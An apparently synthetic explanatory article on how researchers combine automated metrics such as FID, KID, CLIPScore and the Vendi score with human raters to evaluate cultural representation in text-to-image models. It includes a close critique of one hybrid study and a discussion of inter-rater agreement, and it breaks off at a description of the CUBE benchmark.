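# Combining automated scores and human raters to evaluate how AI represents cultures

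## What is being measured, and the two ways of measuring it

Text-to-image models are AI systems that generate pictures from a written prompt. People use them for advertising, illustration and teaching, so the pictures help shape how outsiders see a community and how its members see themselves. Researchers use automated metrics and human raters to test how well these models depict a culture. An automated metric is a score that software computes without a person judging the individual picture. A rater, or annotator in some papers, is a person who looks at the picture and scores or labels it. Hybrid evaluation uses both, in the hope that consistent software and knowledgeable people will make up for each other's weaknesses. Researchers also test language models, which describe cultures in words, with these methods.

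*CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompts about everyday cultural life, includes the prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding". If a model returns an attractive picture of the couple with no sacred fire and no priest, an automated metric that checks how well a picture matches the words of its prompt would probably score it well, since the bride, the groom and the wedding are all there and the prompt mentions neither fire nor priest. A rater who grew up around Hindu weddings would notice what is missing and would then have to decide how much it matters. Under the benchmark's guidelines, raters give 0.5 out of 1 if the missing elements are not central to the scene, and 0 if key elements are missing. Two raters who both notice the missing fire can still give different scores because they disagree about whether it is central.

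### One name for several things

Cultural representation means how a system's outputs depict or describe a group's objects, practices and people. It is a construct, an abstract property that researchers must infer from things they can observe. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) observed that earlier studies mostly left this construct implicit. Those studies used the same word for different goals, which makes their results hard to compare. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues want evaluations to draw on the meanings that the people depicted find in an image.

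Some studies measure how accurately an image shows a named object. When Nayak and colleagues asked for an image of families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year, raters complained that the food in the picture was baozi, a filled bun. In such cases, a reference photograph or a knowledgeable person can supply something close to a right answer.

Other studies measure what share of the pictures each culture gets when the prompt doesn't name one. For example, a study might ask a model for "a wedding" a hundred times and count how many pictures show a white dress. The share describes the whole set, so the set can be skewed even if no single picture of a church wedding is wrong. *Back to the Communities* (2025) starts from evidence that text-to-image models disproportionately reflect Western norms.

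Evaluations can also measure whether images are appropriate in the eyes of the people depicted. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) loosely define appropriateness as how far images align with and respect a community's values, norms and knowledge, and they let the community decide what that means. An accurate image isn't necessarily appropriate. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) gives the example of blind people in Kenya, who want images of blind students getting an education and going on to careers, as well as correctly drawn braille displays, to counter the belief that schooling blind children is pointless when jobs are scarce.

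A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might draw a flawless Hindu wedding on request and a church whenever nobody specifies, and a single figure for "cultural representation" would hide that. (The missing fire sits awkwardly between accuracy and appropriateness. The prompt does not name it, yet plenty of people who know the ceremony would call the picture wrong, not merely disappointing.)

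### From a concept to a number

Social scientists met this difficulty long before AI, with constructs such as ideology and democracy. In 2001 Robert Adcock and David Collier published a framework in the *American Political Science Review* that keeps the concept apart from the instrument, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted it for generative AI. Measurement then takes three steps:

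1. Systematization narrows a broad idea into an explicit definition and ties it to things one can observe.
2. Operationalization builds the instrument, such as a classifier, a set of guidelines for raters or a rule for adding up scores.
3. Application runs the instrument on actual outputs, which somebody has to choose.

Alongside these steps runs what Wallach and colleagues call interrogation, in which researchers ask whether the instrument and its numbers deserve belief.

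The running example is text that demeans social groups. The broad idea covers every group and every sense of "demean". To make it precise, researchers pick the groups and list linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. An output's score is the number of times these patterns occur in it. After settling this definition, the researchers decide who will count the patterns (sociolinguists, members of the groups, or crowdworkers) and write their guidelines. Because the definition is separate from the counting method, members of a group can argue with it without reading any code. They might object, for instance, that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

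For the wedding picture, the first step would be to write down what such a picture has to contain, and according to whom. Couples from different regions may list different things. Researchers skip this step when they go straight to an automated metric, or when they ask raters for a score from 1 to 5 without defining what is being scored, which leaves each rater to use their own definition. Wallach and colleagues found the same lack of definition in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype, which could conflict on, for example, whether a true generalization counts.

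*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) had already argued that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the measure used for it. One of its cases is software that picks American patients for extra care. The designers wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, assumed those were the patients with the greatest needs, and measured need by the cost of care. The cost figures may well have been correct, but they were a poor measure of need, because Black and white patients with comparable needs had different access to care and therefore very different costs. Only 18 percent of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

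### How the automated tools work

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. FID passes every image through Inception, a network for classifying photographs, and keeps 2,048 numbers from one of its layers. It then fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the numbers from each set and computes the distance between the two distributions.

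Kernel Inception Distance (KID), from *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), uses the same numbers without assuming the bell shape. It adds the average similarity of images within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets, so two sets with the same make-up score near zero. For both distances, lower is better. The standard, meaning what an evaluation judges an output against, is the collection of real images. If that collection has few Hindu weddings, closeness to it gives little evidence of how well a model depicts them.

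CLIPScore needs no reference images. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web to turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers, with a picture's list close to that of its caption. The score is 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where c is the list for the text, v is the list for the image, and cos measures how closely their directions match. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the metric to judge captions of photographs, not generated pictures. It tracked human judgement better than older metrics that need reference captions when the descriptions were literal, but reference-based metrics did better on news captions, which require knowledge of the context. This weakness matters because others have since used CLIPScore to evaluate how images represent culture. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must re-examine an instrument's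 validity each time they put it to a new use.

The Vendi score measures diversity as roughly the number of distinct items in a set. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) starts from a table of similarities between every pair of n items, divides it by n, takes its eigenvalues λ (numbers that summarize how the similarities are spread) and computes exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ). The result runs from 1, when all the items are alike, to n, when they have nothing in common. Nayak and colleagues had one model draw four pictures for each prompt and got an average score of 1.5 out of a possible 4. The score needs no reference set, but the user has to choose what counts as similar. It also doesn't measure quality, so four pictures of a wedding could score high even if they all lacked a fire that should be there. Friedman and Dieng advise pairing it with a measure of quality.

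A model judge is a language or vision-language model instructed to score another model's output. It receives the picture, the prompt and often a rubric, a written list of criteria to check one by one. In one version, Nayak and colleagues had GPT-4o write out its reasoning and then give a whole-number score from 0 to 10. Johnson and colleagues warn that a judge trained mostly on Western images may do poorly on other cultures' practices and foods.

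### What raters do

Like a model judge, a human rater gets a picture, a prompt and some instructions. Nayak and colleagues recruited raters through the online platform Prolific at $10 to $15 an hour. Raters had to be born in the country in question, hold its nationality, have spent most of their first 18 years there and still live there, though the researchers relaxed the last condition for China. Three raters scored each picture.

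Each rater first grades how well the picture matches the prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1. If the grade is below 1, the rater says what went wrong and whether the fault lies in something the prompt states, something the culture leads one to expect, or both. For faults in what the prompt states, the rater also marks the words that the picture doesn't match. The rater then flags stereotypes, grades the image quality and gives an overall score from 1 to 5.

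Qadri and colleagues had people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India write their own prompts, comment on the resulting pictures instead of grading them, and then discuss them in workshops. They left "good" and "representation" undefined so that participants could define them. This method produces many reasons for people's judgments, but nothing that is easy to average.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when somebody repeats it or another rater makes it. Validity is how well it captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, which researchers support with several kinds of evidence: whether the numbers look plausible, whether they cover the whole construct, whether they agree with measures researchers already trust, and what happens when people act on them.

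FID can be reliable without being valid, giving nearly the same wrong answer each time. *Demystifying MMD GANs* reports a comparison of the training and test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Both sets come from the same source, so the distance between them should be close to zero. With 10,000 images, FID was about 8.1, with a standard deviation below 0.5 across repetitions. In another experiment, estimates from 50,000 samples reliably ranked two models in the wrong order.

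CLIPScore's rating of the wedding picture is a clearer example. The model's weights are fixed, so the same picture and prompt will get the same score next year, but that consistency doesn't show whether the missing fire lowered the score.

With human raters, the first worry is usually inter-rater agreement, which is how closely different raters' scores of the same items match. Jacobs and Wallach left it out of their account as less immediately relevant to quantitative methods, but it has to be included when raters are part of the instrument. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. A high alpha does not establish validity, since raters who share a misconception will agree about it.

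The usual way to check an automated metric is to correlate it with human ratings. But Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security. For example, two scores for the risk of reoffending that both count arrests will tend to agree, but both will miss crimes that led to no arrest.

### Three ways to combine them

An evaluation is hybrid when its result depends on both automated scoring and human judgements made for that evaluation. An evaluation that uses only CLIPScore is not hybrid, even though CLIP was trained on captions that people wrote.

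In the simplest design, researchers compute FID or CLIPScore for a set of pictures, ask raters about the same pictures, and publish both results side by side. When the results conflict, readers have to decide which to believe without guidance from the design.

In a second form, people set the standard and a machine applies it. Johnson and colleagues held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They turned participants' comments about objects such as the guide cane and the mridangam, a drum, into rubrics, then explored whether a model judge could apply them. People can also set the standard by rating a few hundred pictures, from which a model learns to predict their ratings of new ones. Either way, most of the human effort comes at the start, and the machine can then keep scoring indefinitely.

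The third form corrects machine scores with human ratings. Suppose a model judge approves 80 percent of 10,000 pictures. Raters then look at a random 200 of them and approve 63 percent, while the judge approved 78 percent of the same 200. The judge's approval rate on that sample is 15 points higher than the raters', so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 80 minus 15, or 65 percent. This correction assumes that the raters' verdict is the right standard, and it doesn't settle whose verdict to use when one rater gives the wedding without a fire 0.5 and another gives it 0.

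## An early hybrid study of cultural images, step by step

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used the side-by-side design in *Partiality and Misconception* and called it a hybrid of machine and human evaluation. They wrote that automated metrics are hard to interpret and often clash with what people see. Citing a 2023 audit by Otani and colleagues, they added that human evaluation tends to be unreliable and hard to repeat. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 and DALL-E 2, which are long superseded, so the scores are now only of historical interest. The design is still instructive, partly because the metrics and the raters ranked the three models differently.

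### Countries, objects and photographs

The countries come from GLOBE, a 2004 study that sorted 62 countries into ten cultural clusters, and from a later extension that covered most of the world. Zhang and colleagues generally took the three most populous countries in each cluster, so China, Japan and Vietnam stand for the Confucian one. (Their list puts Switzerland in the Nordic cluster, beside Denmark and Finland.)

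They then chose nine subjects. Five cover material culture (food, apparel, architecture, artwork and handicraft), and the other four are mythical figures, performances, games and festivals. They left out ritual, which would probably have included a Hindu wedding ceremony, because the models drew it badly. This is a questionable reason to exclude a subject, since the study was testing how well models draw culture.

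The team wanted three objects for each country and subject, or 810 in all, but found 752. They could not find three representative kinds of architecture for Nigeria or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example. To choose the objects, the team searched the web for names that came up often, and two professors of cross-cultural studies helped pick the best known and most recognizable. The Chinese foods are mantou, baozi and shao bing.

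The team then collected 50 authentic photographs of each object by hand and checked its characteristics against books, with the professors' guidance. The 37,600 photographs make up UCOGC (Unique Cultural Objects from Global Clusters), the study's standard for judging whether a model draws an object correctly.

The researchers gave each model three kinds of prompt. In neutral prompts, they asked for "a special" food or festival "from a country" without naming the country, and generated 1,500 pictures per subject from each model. Country prompts named one of the 30 countries and produced 50 pictures per subject. Object prompts named the object and its subject, and also produced 50 pictures each. In total, the models produced 193,700 pictures. When the researchers tried "traditional" instead of "special" in the neutral prompts, countries with long histories turned up more often.

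### Which question went to which method

| Question | Pictures used | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Which cultures appear when the prompt names none? | Neutral prompts | Image classifiers |
| How varied are the pictures of one country? | Country prompts | Vendi score |
| How often does a model just paste in national symbols? | Country prompts | Vote of three raters |
| Does a named object look like the real thing? | Object prompts | FID, KID and human ratings |

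Only the last question went to both software and people.

For the first, Zhang and colleagues adapted two existing image-recognition networks, ResNet50V2 and ViT-B/16, into 18 classifiers, two for each subject. They trained these on the country-prompt pictures, then used them to sort the neutral pictures among the 30 countries. The standard was therefore the image models' own pictures of each country. A neutral picture of a house counts as Danish if it resembles the models' pictures for Denmark, whether or not anyone in Denmark lives in such a house. The classifiers also had to assign every picture to one of the 30 countries, even if it looked like none of them.

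Zhang and colleagues compared each cluster's share of the pictures with its share of the world's population, on the view that a fair model would match the two. The cluster containing India, Indonesia and Pakistan has 32.9 percent of the population in their figures but got an average of 5.4 percent of the neutral pictures. The African cluster has 14.6 percent of the population and got 6.9 percent of the pictures. Clusters with lower GDP per person tended to appear less.

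The two types of classifier often gave different answers. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ResNet classifiers assigned 22.9 percent of neutral pictures to the Confucian cluster, close to its 22 percent share of the population, while the ViT classifiers assigned it only 8.5 percent. Whether the model appears to represent the cluster fairly therefore depends on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they averaged the two sets of results. In their comparison with population, however, only the figures for Stable Diffusion 2.1 are averages, and those for the other two models match the ResNet results alone. Averaging throughout would barely change the African figure and would lower the figure for India's cluster to about 4.8 percent, so the main finding would still hold.

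It is less clear which culture the models default to. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used a different method to study this, grouping pictures by their CLIP features and comparing how each country's pictures were distributed across the groups. Across five models, pictures from prompts that named no country were closest to those for the United States. DALL-E 2 fits that pattern in Zhang and colleagues' data, where nearly a quarter of its neutral pictures were assigned to the English-speaking cluster. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, however, that share was only about 3 percent, and the Eastern European and Latin European clusters had the largest shares.

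All three models had their highest Vendi scores, which measure diversity, for the United States. Scores were most uneven for architecture, with Iran low and Denmark high. Zhang and colleagues interpret low scores as a sign of homogenized images that may feed stereotypes, which is plausible, but no rater checked it. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark of cultural objects, compared Vendi scores with human ratings and found almost no correlation (−0.02 to 0.05), though it calculated the scores for whole categories such as dumplings.

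Only human raters handled the third question, because software has trouble recognizing what Zhang and colleagues call patchwork. A typical example is a garment with the national flag worked into its pattern. Three people looked at each of the 40,500 country-prompt pictures, and a picture counted as patchwork if at least two of them saw patchwork in it. The rate reached 26.5 percent for performances and 21.9 percent for apparel. Canada had the most patchwork under both versions of Stable Diffusion, including 47 of the 50 pictures of Canadian apparel from version 1.5.

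For DALL-E 2 the worst country was the United States. On the automated measures, this was the country the model served best: its cluster was heavily overrepresented in the neutral pictures and its own pictures were the most varied. A study without raters would have missed that many of them were stuck together from flags. This is the best case in the paper for using both methods, and it comes from giving them different questions. (The published counts don't separate unanimous votes from splits of two to one, so they give no idea how obvious the patchwork was.)

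### How the raters scored objects

Zhang and colleagues recruited 47 volunteers offline to rate fidelity, meaning how closely a picture resembles the real object. The two professors trained the volunteers, who each learned the features of 48 objects and took a qualification test. They then scored pictures from 1 to 5 for similarity to the authentic photographs, which they could consult at any time.

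Each of the 47 volunteers rated 48 objects, which works out to three raters for each of the 752 objects. Those three scored 10 of the 50 pictures that each model had made of the object, or a fifth of them. Nayak and colleagues, who list UCOGC among earlier benchmarks, count 67,620 annotations, or roughly 1,440 per volunteer.

The volunteers had a narrow task, which did not include judging whether a picture was respectful or whether anyone would wear the clothing shown on that occasion. With the photographs in view, a volunteer could score a picture of a Vietnamese dress without having any opinion about Vietnamese dress. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that most datasets for testing image understanding stop at naming objects. These datasets rarely include questions about whether an item belongs in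 a home or a ritual, or what it symbolizes.

### The metrics and the raters disagree

For FID and KID, lower is better.

| Model | Mean FID | Mean KID | Mean human score (of 5) | Objects scoring below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 66.1 | 0.032 | 2.92 | 56.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 75.5 | 0.052 | 3.04 | 52.7% |
| DALL-E 2 | 73.3 | 0.039 | 3.06 | 43.8% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came first on both metrics but last in the human ratings. The mean human ratings are close, and Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which model was best. The last column separates the models more clearly. It also shows that the headline claim, that the models misrepresent over half of cultural objects, holds for the two versions of Stable Diffusion but not for DALL-E 2. The claim depends on counting any score below 3, which meant "so-so or ok similarity", as a misrepresentation.

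The disagreement is starker within individual subjects. The model with the best KID didn't get the best human score in any of the nine, though choosing a model at random would match the raters' favorite in about three. In six subjects, the model with the best KID got the worst human score. Raters liked Stable Diffusion 2.1's handicrafts most, at 3.63, but those images had the worst FID and KID of the three models. The same was true of DALL-E 2's images of performances. Some of the gaps are tiny (2.556 against 2.546 for mythical figures), so the count across the nine subjects is only rough evidence, but it doesn't support using KID in place of raters here.

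The reported FID of 0.002 for Stable Diffusion 2.1's festival images can't be right. Taken literally, it would mean the generated festivals were almost indistinguishable from the photographs. Every other FID in the study lies between 50 and 100, and even the two sets of real CIFAR-10 photographs mentioned earlier were about 8 apart. The same festival images have an ordinary KID of 0.049, and raters gave them 2.72.

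Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures may not fit the bell-shaped distribution that FID assumes. A poor fit could distort the score, but a score of 0.002 would require the averages and spreads of 2,048 features to match almost perfectly. An error in the calculation or the table seems more likely. Without the 0.002 score, the model's mean FID rises from 75.5 to about 84.9, which moves it from just behind DALL-E 2 to far behind, although the raters scored the two models almost equally.

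Zhang and colleagues point to known weaknesses of FID and KID to explain why the metrics and the raters disagree so much. Both metrics depend on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Resizing or compressing a picture can also change FID a lot, even when a person would hardly notice the difference.

The way they ran the comparison may matter as much. They calculated FID and KID once per subject, pooling all the objects in that subject. If a model drew biryani when prompted for naan and naan when prompted for biryani, the pool of food pictures, and therefore the scores, would be the same as if it had got both right. The raters compared each picture with photographs of the object in its prompt, so they would have marked down every swapped picture.

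Rege and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They used software to compare generated pictures of each object with real photographs of it, then correlated the scores with human ratings of similarity. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correlations were moderate and in the right direction, between 0.45 and 0.52 depending on the network. They also used newer networks than the one FID uses, so pooling may not be the full explanation.

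### Letting the human score decide

Zhang and colleagues resolved the conflict by making the human score the "ultimate criterion" for fidelity. Given how they calculated the metrics, this was the better choice, because the raters at least compared like with like.

But under this rule, no value of FID or KID could have changed the verdict. The fidelity part therefore isn't hybrid by the definition given earlier, because its result depends only on the raters. The study as a whole still qualifies, because Zhang and colleagues used software to answer two of the other questions. They wanted a hybrid because they worried that human evaluation might be unreliable, but a metric can't guard against that if human ratings override it in every disagreement. They seem to have recognized this, since their closing section proposes hybrids of automatic and manual evaluation as future work.

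The reliability of the fidelity scores therefore depends on how the researchers prepared the raters. They report very high agreement between raters, measured with the intraclass correlation coefficient. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The coefficient was 0.976 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.985 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.989 for DALL-E 2.

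The coefficient comes in several forms, and the researchers don't specify which one they used. If 0.976 describes the average of three raters, the standard conversion gives about 0.93 for a single rater, which is still very high. If the researchers first averaged each rater's scores over an object's ten pictures, many disagreements about individual pictures would have cancelled out before they calculated the coefficient.

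Other studies of cultural images come nowhere near this. Nayak and colleagues, whose raters judged pictures from their own upbringing, report Krippendorff's alphas of 0.28 to 0.36. The two coefficients aren't interchangeable, but the gap is far too wide for that to be the main reason. Showing people photographs doesn't seem to be enough either. Rege and colleagues asked three people from the relevant country to rank four real photographs by their similarity to a generated picture. Agreement was about 0.77 on a scale where random orderings would average 0.5. (Theirs was a harder task in one respect, since all four photographs showed the same object.)

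So the training probably explains much of the agreement. The two professors helped choose the objects, guided the checking of the photographs and taught the raters what to look for. When three raters give a picture the same score, it shows that they learned what they were taught, but their scores are not independent judgments of what the object should look like. If the 50 photographs of a bread left out a regional variety, all three raters would mark that variety down, and averaging their scores would not correct the error.

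The object list shows how such a mistake could pass unnoticed. The three foods it lists as Russian are Tula gingerbread, хлеб and lobster bisque, which is a French soup. Raters with 50 photographs of lobster bisque could agree perfectly about whether a model had drawn it well, and nothing in their task would have prompted them to question whether it was Russian.

The list includes хлеб, the Russian word for bread, among the objects the models got wrong. If the prompt used the word as the list prints it, the models may have failed to read Cyrillic, which would be little evidence of whether they can draw Russian bread. The intraclass correlation would be just as high whether the models failed to read the word or failed to draw the bread.

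People from the 30 countries might have caught some of this. Rege and colleagues compared similar earlier studies and found none that asked raters whether they identified with the culture in question. Zhang and colleagues used a test to qualify their raters. They acknowledge a concern about how representative their volunteers were, and propose adding online crowdworkers while keeping the experts.

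### What later studies did with it

Zhang and colleagues released UCOGC as a benchmark and as training material. The later benchmarks discussed here cite or resemble it but use their own collections. Nayak and colleagues and Rege and colleagues both list it in tables of earlier work but disagree on its size. Nayak's group counts 752 prompts for 30 countries, while Rege's group counts 595 objects for 10 regions. Both tables record that Zhang and colleagues did not test their metrics against human judgement. Zhang and colleagues printed the automated and human scores side by side but never calculated how well one tracked the other.

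Rege and colleagues object that collections like UCOGC are expensive to extend, because each extension means hiring experts again. They took their own 300 objects, with photographs, from Wikimedia, the family of sites behind Wikipedia. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) stayed closer to the older approach of relying on experts. Its dataset, CultureBench, consists largely of pictures from Google Image Search that a team of cross-cultural experts reviewed by hand, removing those that conveyed stereotypes. The experts also defined subdivisions within each broad cultural group. UCOGC has little room for such subdivisions because it has only three objects per country and subject.

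The prompts have changed too. In the earlier study, a request for "Drop", a Dutch food, produced drops of water. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model hadn't learned the object, but the ambiguous name could equally explain it. Rege and colleagues filtered out ambiguous names and made the amount of help in the prompt part of the measurement. A model asked for "banku" drew a bank. When "from Ghana" was added, it drew a man. It drew something like the real food only when the prompt explained that banku is a type of dumpling. Rege and colleagues write that a Ghanaian rater would still find the result generic.

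They also had raters evaluate Stable Diffusion 1.5 again, alongside two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 [dev]. This time, the raters were nationals of the country each object came from. For similarity to real photographs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 2.09 out of 5, FLUX.1 2.16 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 2.40. On a public leaderboard of general image quality, where visitors choose between two pictures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would be expected to beat the old model 93 percent of the time.

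## How far human raters agree about culture

An average such as 2.09 out of 5 doesn't show how much the raters agreed. Three people who each give a picture 2 produce the same average as three who give it 1, 1 and 4, but only the matching scores give much reason to expect a 2 from the next person. Researchers therefore publish an agreement coefficient alongside the average. For cultural images, these coefficients are mostly low, and they also depend on factors unrelated to how well the raters know the culture.

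### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of pictures on which two raters give the same verdict. But if nearly every picture gets the same verdict, two people who barely look will still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two raters who sort items into categories, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if they kept their overall approval rates but gave their verdicts at random.

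Suppose two raters approve or reject 100 pictures and agree on 90 of them. If each approves 50, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80. If each approves 90, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. In the second case, they both reject just five of the same pictures, so there is little evidence that they can pick out the same bad ones. Equally careful raters can therefore have a lower kappa when they judge a model that gets nearly everything right than when they judge a mediocre one.

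Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. In their basic forms, both kappas treat every disagreement as equally serious, so two raters who give a 4 and a 5 are counted as disagreeing as much as two who give a 1 and a 5.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and lets the researcher decide how much each disagreement counts:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same picture, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. One common version squares the differences, so on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, a split between 0 and 1 counts four times as much as a split between 0 and 0.5. In the example with 100 pictures, alpha is almost the same as kappa, at 0.80 and 0.45.

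Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the alpha coefficient, advised researchers to aim for 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. At an alpha of 0.32, which is typical for cultural images, two people rating the same picture disagree 68 percent as much as two people each rating a randomly chosen picture.

### The 2023 audit

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) audited 37 papers on text-to-image models, most of them from computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen relied on automated metrics alone. None of the 20 that used human evaluation reported how much the raters agreed. Of those 20, 18 gave the number of samples, 11 gave the number of raters and only four gave the number of ratings per sample.

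Otani and colleagues then had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rate 100 real photographs and 100 Stable Diffusion pictures for fidelity and for alignment with a caption. Fidelity here means looking like a real photograph, not resembling a particular cultural object. One version of the form used ordinary five-point labels, and the other had more specific questions and labels. With the more specific form, alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity and from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment.

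The fidelity result is harder to interpret because the two forms asked different questions. The vague form asked about general quality, while the specific one asked whether the picture looked real or AI-generated. Half the pictures were real, so the specific question had a right answer. The rise for alignment is better evidence that wording matters, since the new form of that question mainly replaced loose quantifiers with more precise ones.

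The choice of workers mattered as much. The table gives the results for four ways of screening them, all with the specific form.

| Workers admitted | Alpha, fidelity | Alpha, alignment | Mean fidelity, generated | Mean fidelity, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with a long, well-rated work record | 0.11 | 0.10 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| The same, in English-speaking countries | 0.39 | 0.26 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
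| The same, after a short skills test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Adults with Amazon's "Master" status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The least screened workers were also the fastest, with a median of 12 seconds per task against 25 for the Masters. They scored the generated pictures more than a point higher, which cut the gap between generated and real pictures from 1.93 to 0.97. Poor screening therefore made the model look much better, in addition to scattering the scores at random.

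Otani and colleagues used only Masters in their main study. Alpha was 0.41 for fidelity and 0.48 for alignment on captions of everyday photographs, but only 0.13 and 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. They suggest that raters struggle to judge complicated prompts and badly failed pictures. The everyday set also included real photographs, while DrawBench didn't, which probably contributed to the difference. Real photographs almost always score high, which widens the spread of scores and raises Dₑ, so the same amount of disagreement yields a higher alpha.

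They also tested how many prompts and raters a study needs. When they repeatedly drew random subsets of their 1,000 everyday prompts, the ranking of four models stabilized only with more than 100 prompts, though they give the number as more than 500 elsewhere in the paper. Many of the papers in their audit used fewer than 100 samples per model. To test the number of raters, they collected 60 ratings of a real photograph and 60 of a Stable Diffusion picture for each of 13 captions. When they sampled only a few of these ratings per picture, the generated pictures occasionally scored higher than the real photographs on matching the photographs' own captions.

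Reporting seems to have improved since. The cultural studies below all publish some measure of agreement, and so do recent papers on other subjects. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a benchmark for pictures that contain long texts, uses three ratings per picture and reports alpha for each of its four criteria. But a handful of papers can't show how common this has become, and some of the published measures are hard to interpret. *TangPoetryBench* (2026), which tests illustrations of classical Chinese poems, reports that pairs of raters came within one level of each other on cultural coherence 87.8 percent of the time. On a five-point scale, two people choosing at random would do so 52 percent of the time, and chance agreement would be far higher if most scores were near one end of the scale.

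### Raters from ten countries

CulturalFrames, the benchmark with the Hindu wedding prompt, provides some of the most detailed evidence on how people rate pictures of their own culture. Nayak and colleagues started with Cultural Atlas, an educational resource about the customs of Australia's migrant communities. They used GPT-4o to turn its descriptions into prompts about greetings, etiquette, family, religion and important dates. They kept a prompt only if at least two of three people from the relevant country recognized the scene and felt it fitted their culture's values.

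This left 983 prompts for Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Four models produced 3,637 pictures from them. One model, Imagen 3, refused almost 30 percent of the prompts, mainly because of a policy against depicting children. Each picture received three ratings, for a total of 10,911. The 390 raters gave about 28 ratings each, and the number of raters per country ranged from 25 in Japan to 83 in South Africa.

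Alpha was 0.32 for how well the picture matched the prompt and its cultural context, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. Across countries, alpha for the match with the prompt ranged from 0.24 to 0.42. All of these are far below 0.667. Nayak and colleagues point out that a large, varied pool of raters brings more interpretations than a small, uniform one, which lowers agreement. This is a fair defense, because high agreement isn't always a sign of a better study. A researcher could probably raise alpha just by choosing raters with similar backgrounds.

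The lowest of the three figures is for image quality, where raters looked for flaws that have little to do with culture, such as blurred faces and extra fingers. The alphas for cultural match fall between those Otani's group got for everyday captions and for DrawBench. People disagree when they rate generated pictures of any kind, so a low alpha in a cultural study doesn't by itself show that raters disagree because of culture.

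Nayak and colleagues also checked whether men and women, or younger and older people, scored the match with the prompt differently. They compared the sexes on the 2,248 pictures that both had rated. Men averaged 0.74 out of 1 and women 0.72. That gap of 0.02 is hardly more than the 0.01 the researchers found when they split the ratings at random. The gaps were much larger in some countries, and their direction varied. In Chile, women averaged 0.80 and men 0.68, while in China women averaged 0.60 and men 0.70.

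Age made more difference overall. Raters aged 18 to 24 averaged 0.75, those aged 25 to 44 averaged 0.74, and those over 45 averaged 0.68. Nayak and colleagues suggest that older people may judge more strictly because they have deeper roots in the culture. The gap was widest in Chile, where the youngest group averaged 0.77 and the oldest averaged 0.45.

The age gaps within countries should be interpreted cautiously. Chile had 35 raters with an average age of 31, so its oldest group was probably very small, and one or two strict raters could account for the 0.45 gap. The random split doesn't rule this out because it divides each person's ratings between both halves, so a strict rater affects both about equally. In the real age groups, all of a person's ratings are in the same group. A better test would randomly reassign raters between age groups within each country, keeping each person's ratings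 together. The overall age gap is more believable because it is based on far more raters.

### Agreement in other studies

*Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) introduced CUBE, a benchmark of dishes, landmarks, clothing and art from eight countries. Three trained raters from the relevant country judged each picture, with a "golden set" of examples for reference. They first said whether the picture showed something one might see in their country. If it did, they rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the named item and how realistic it looked.

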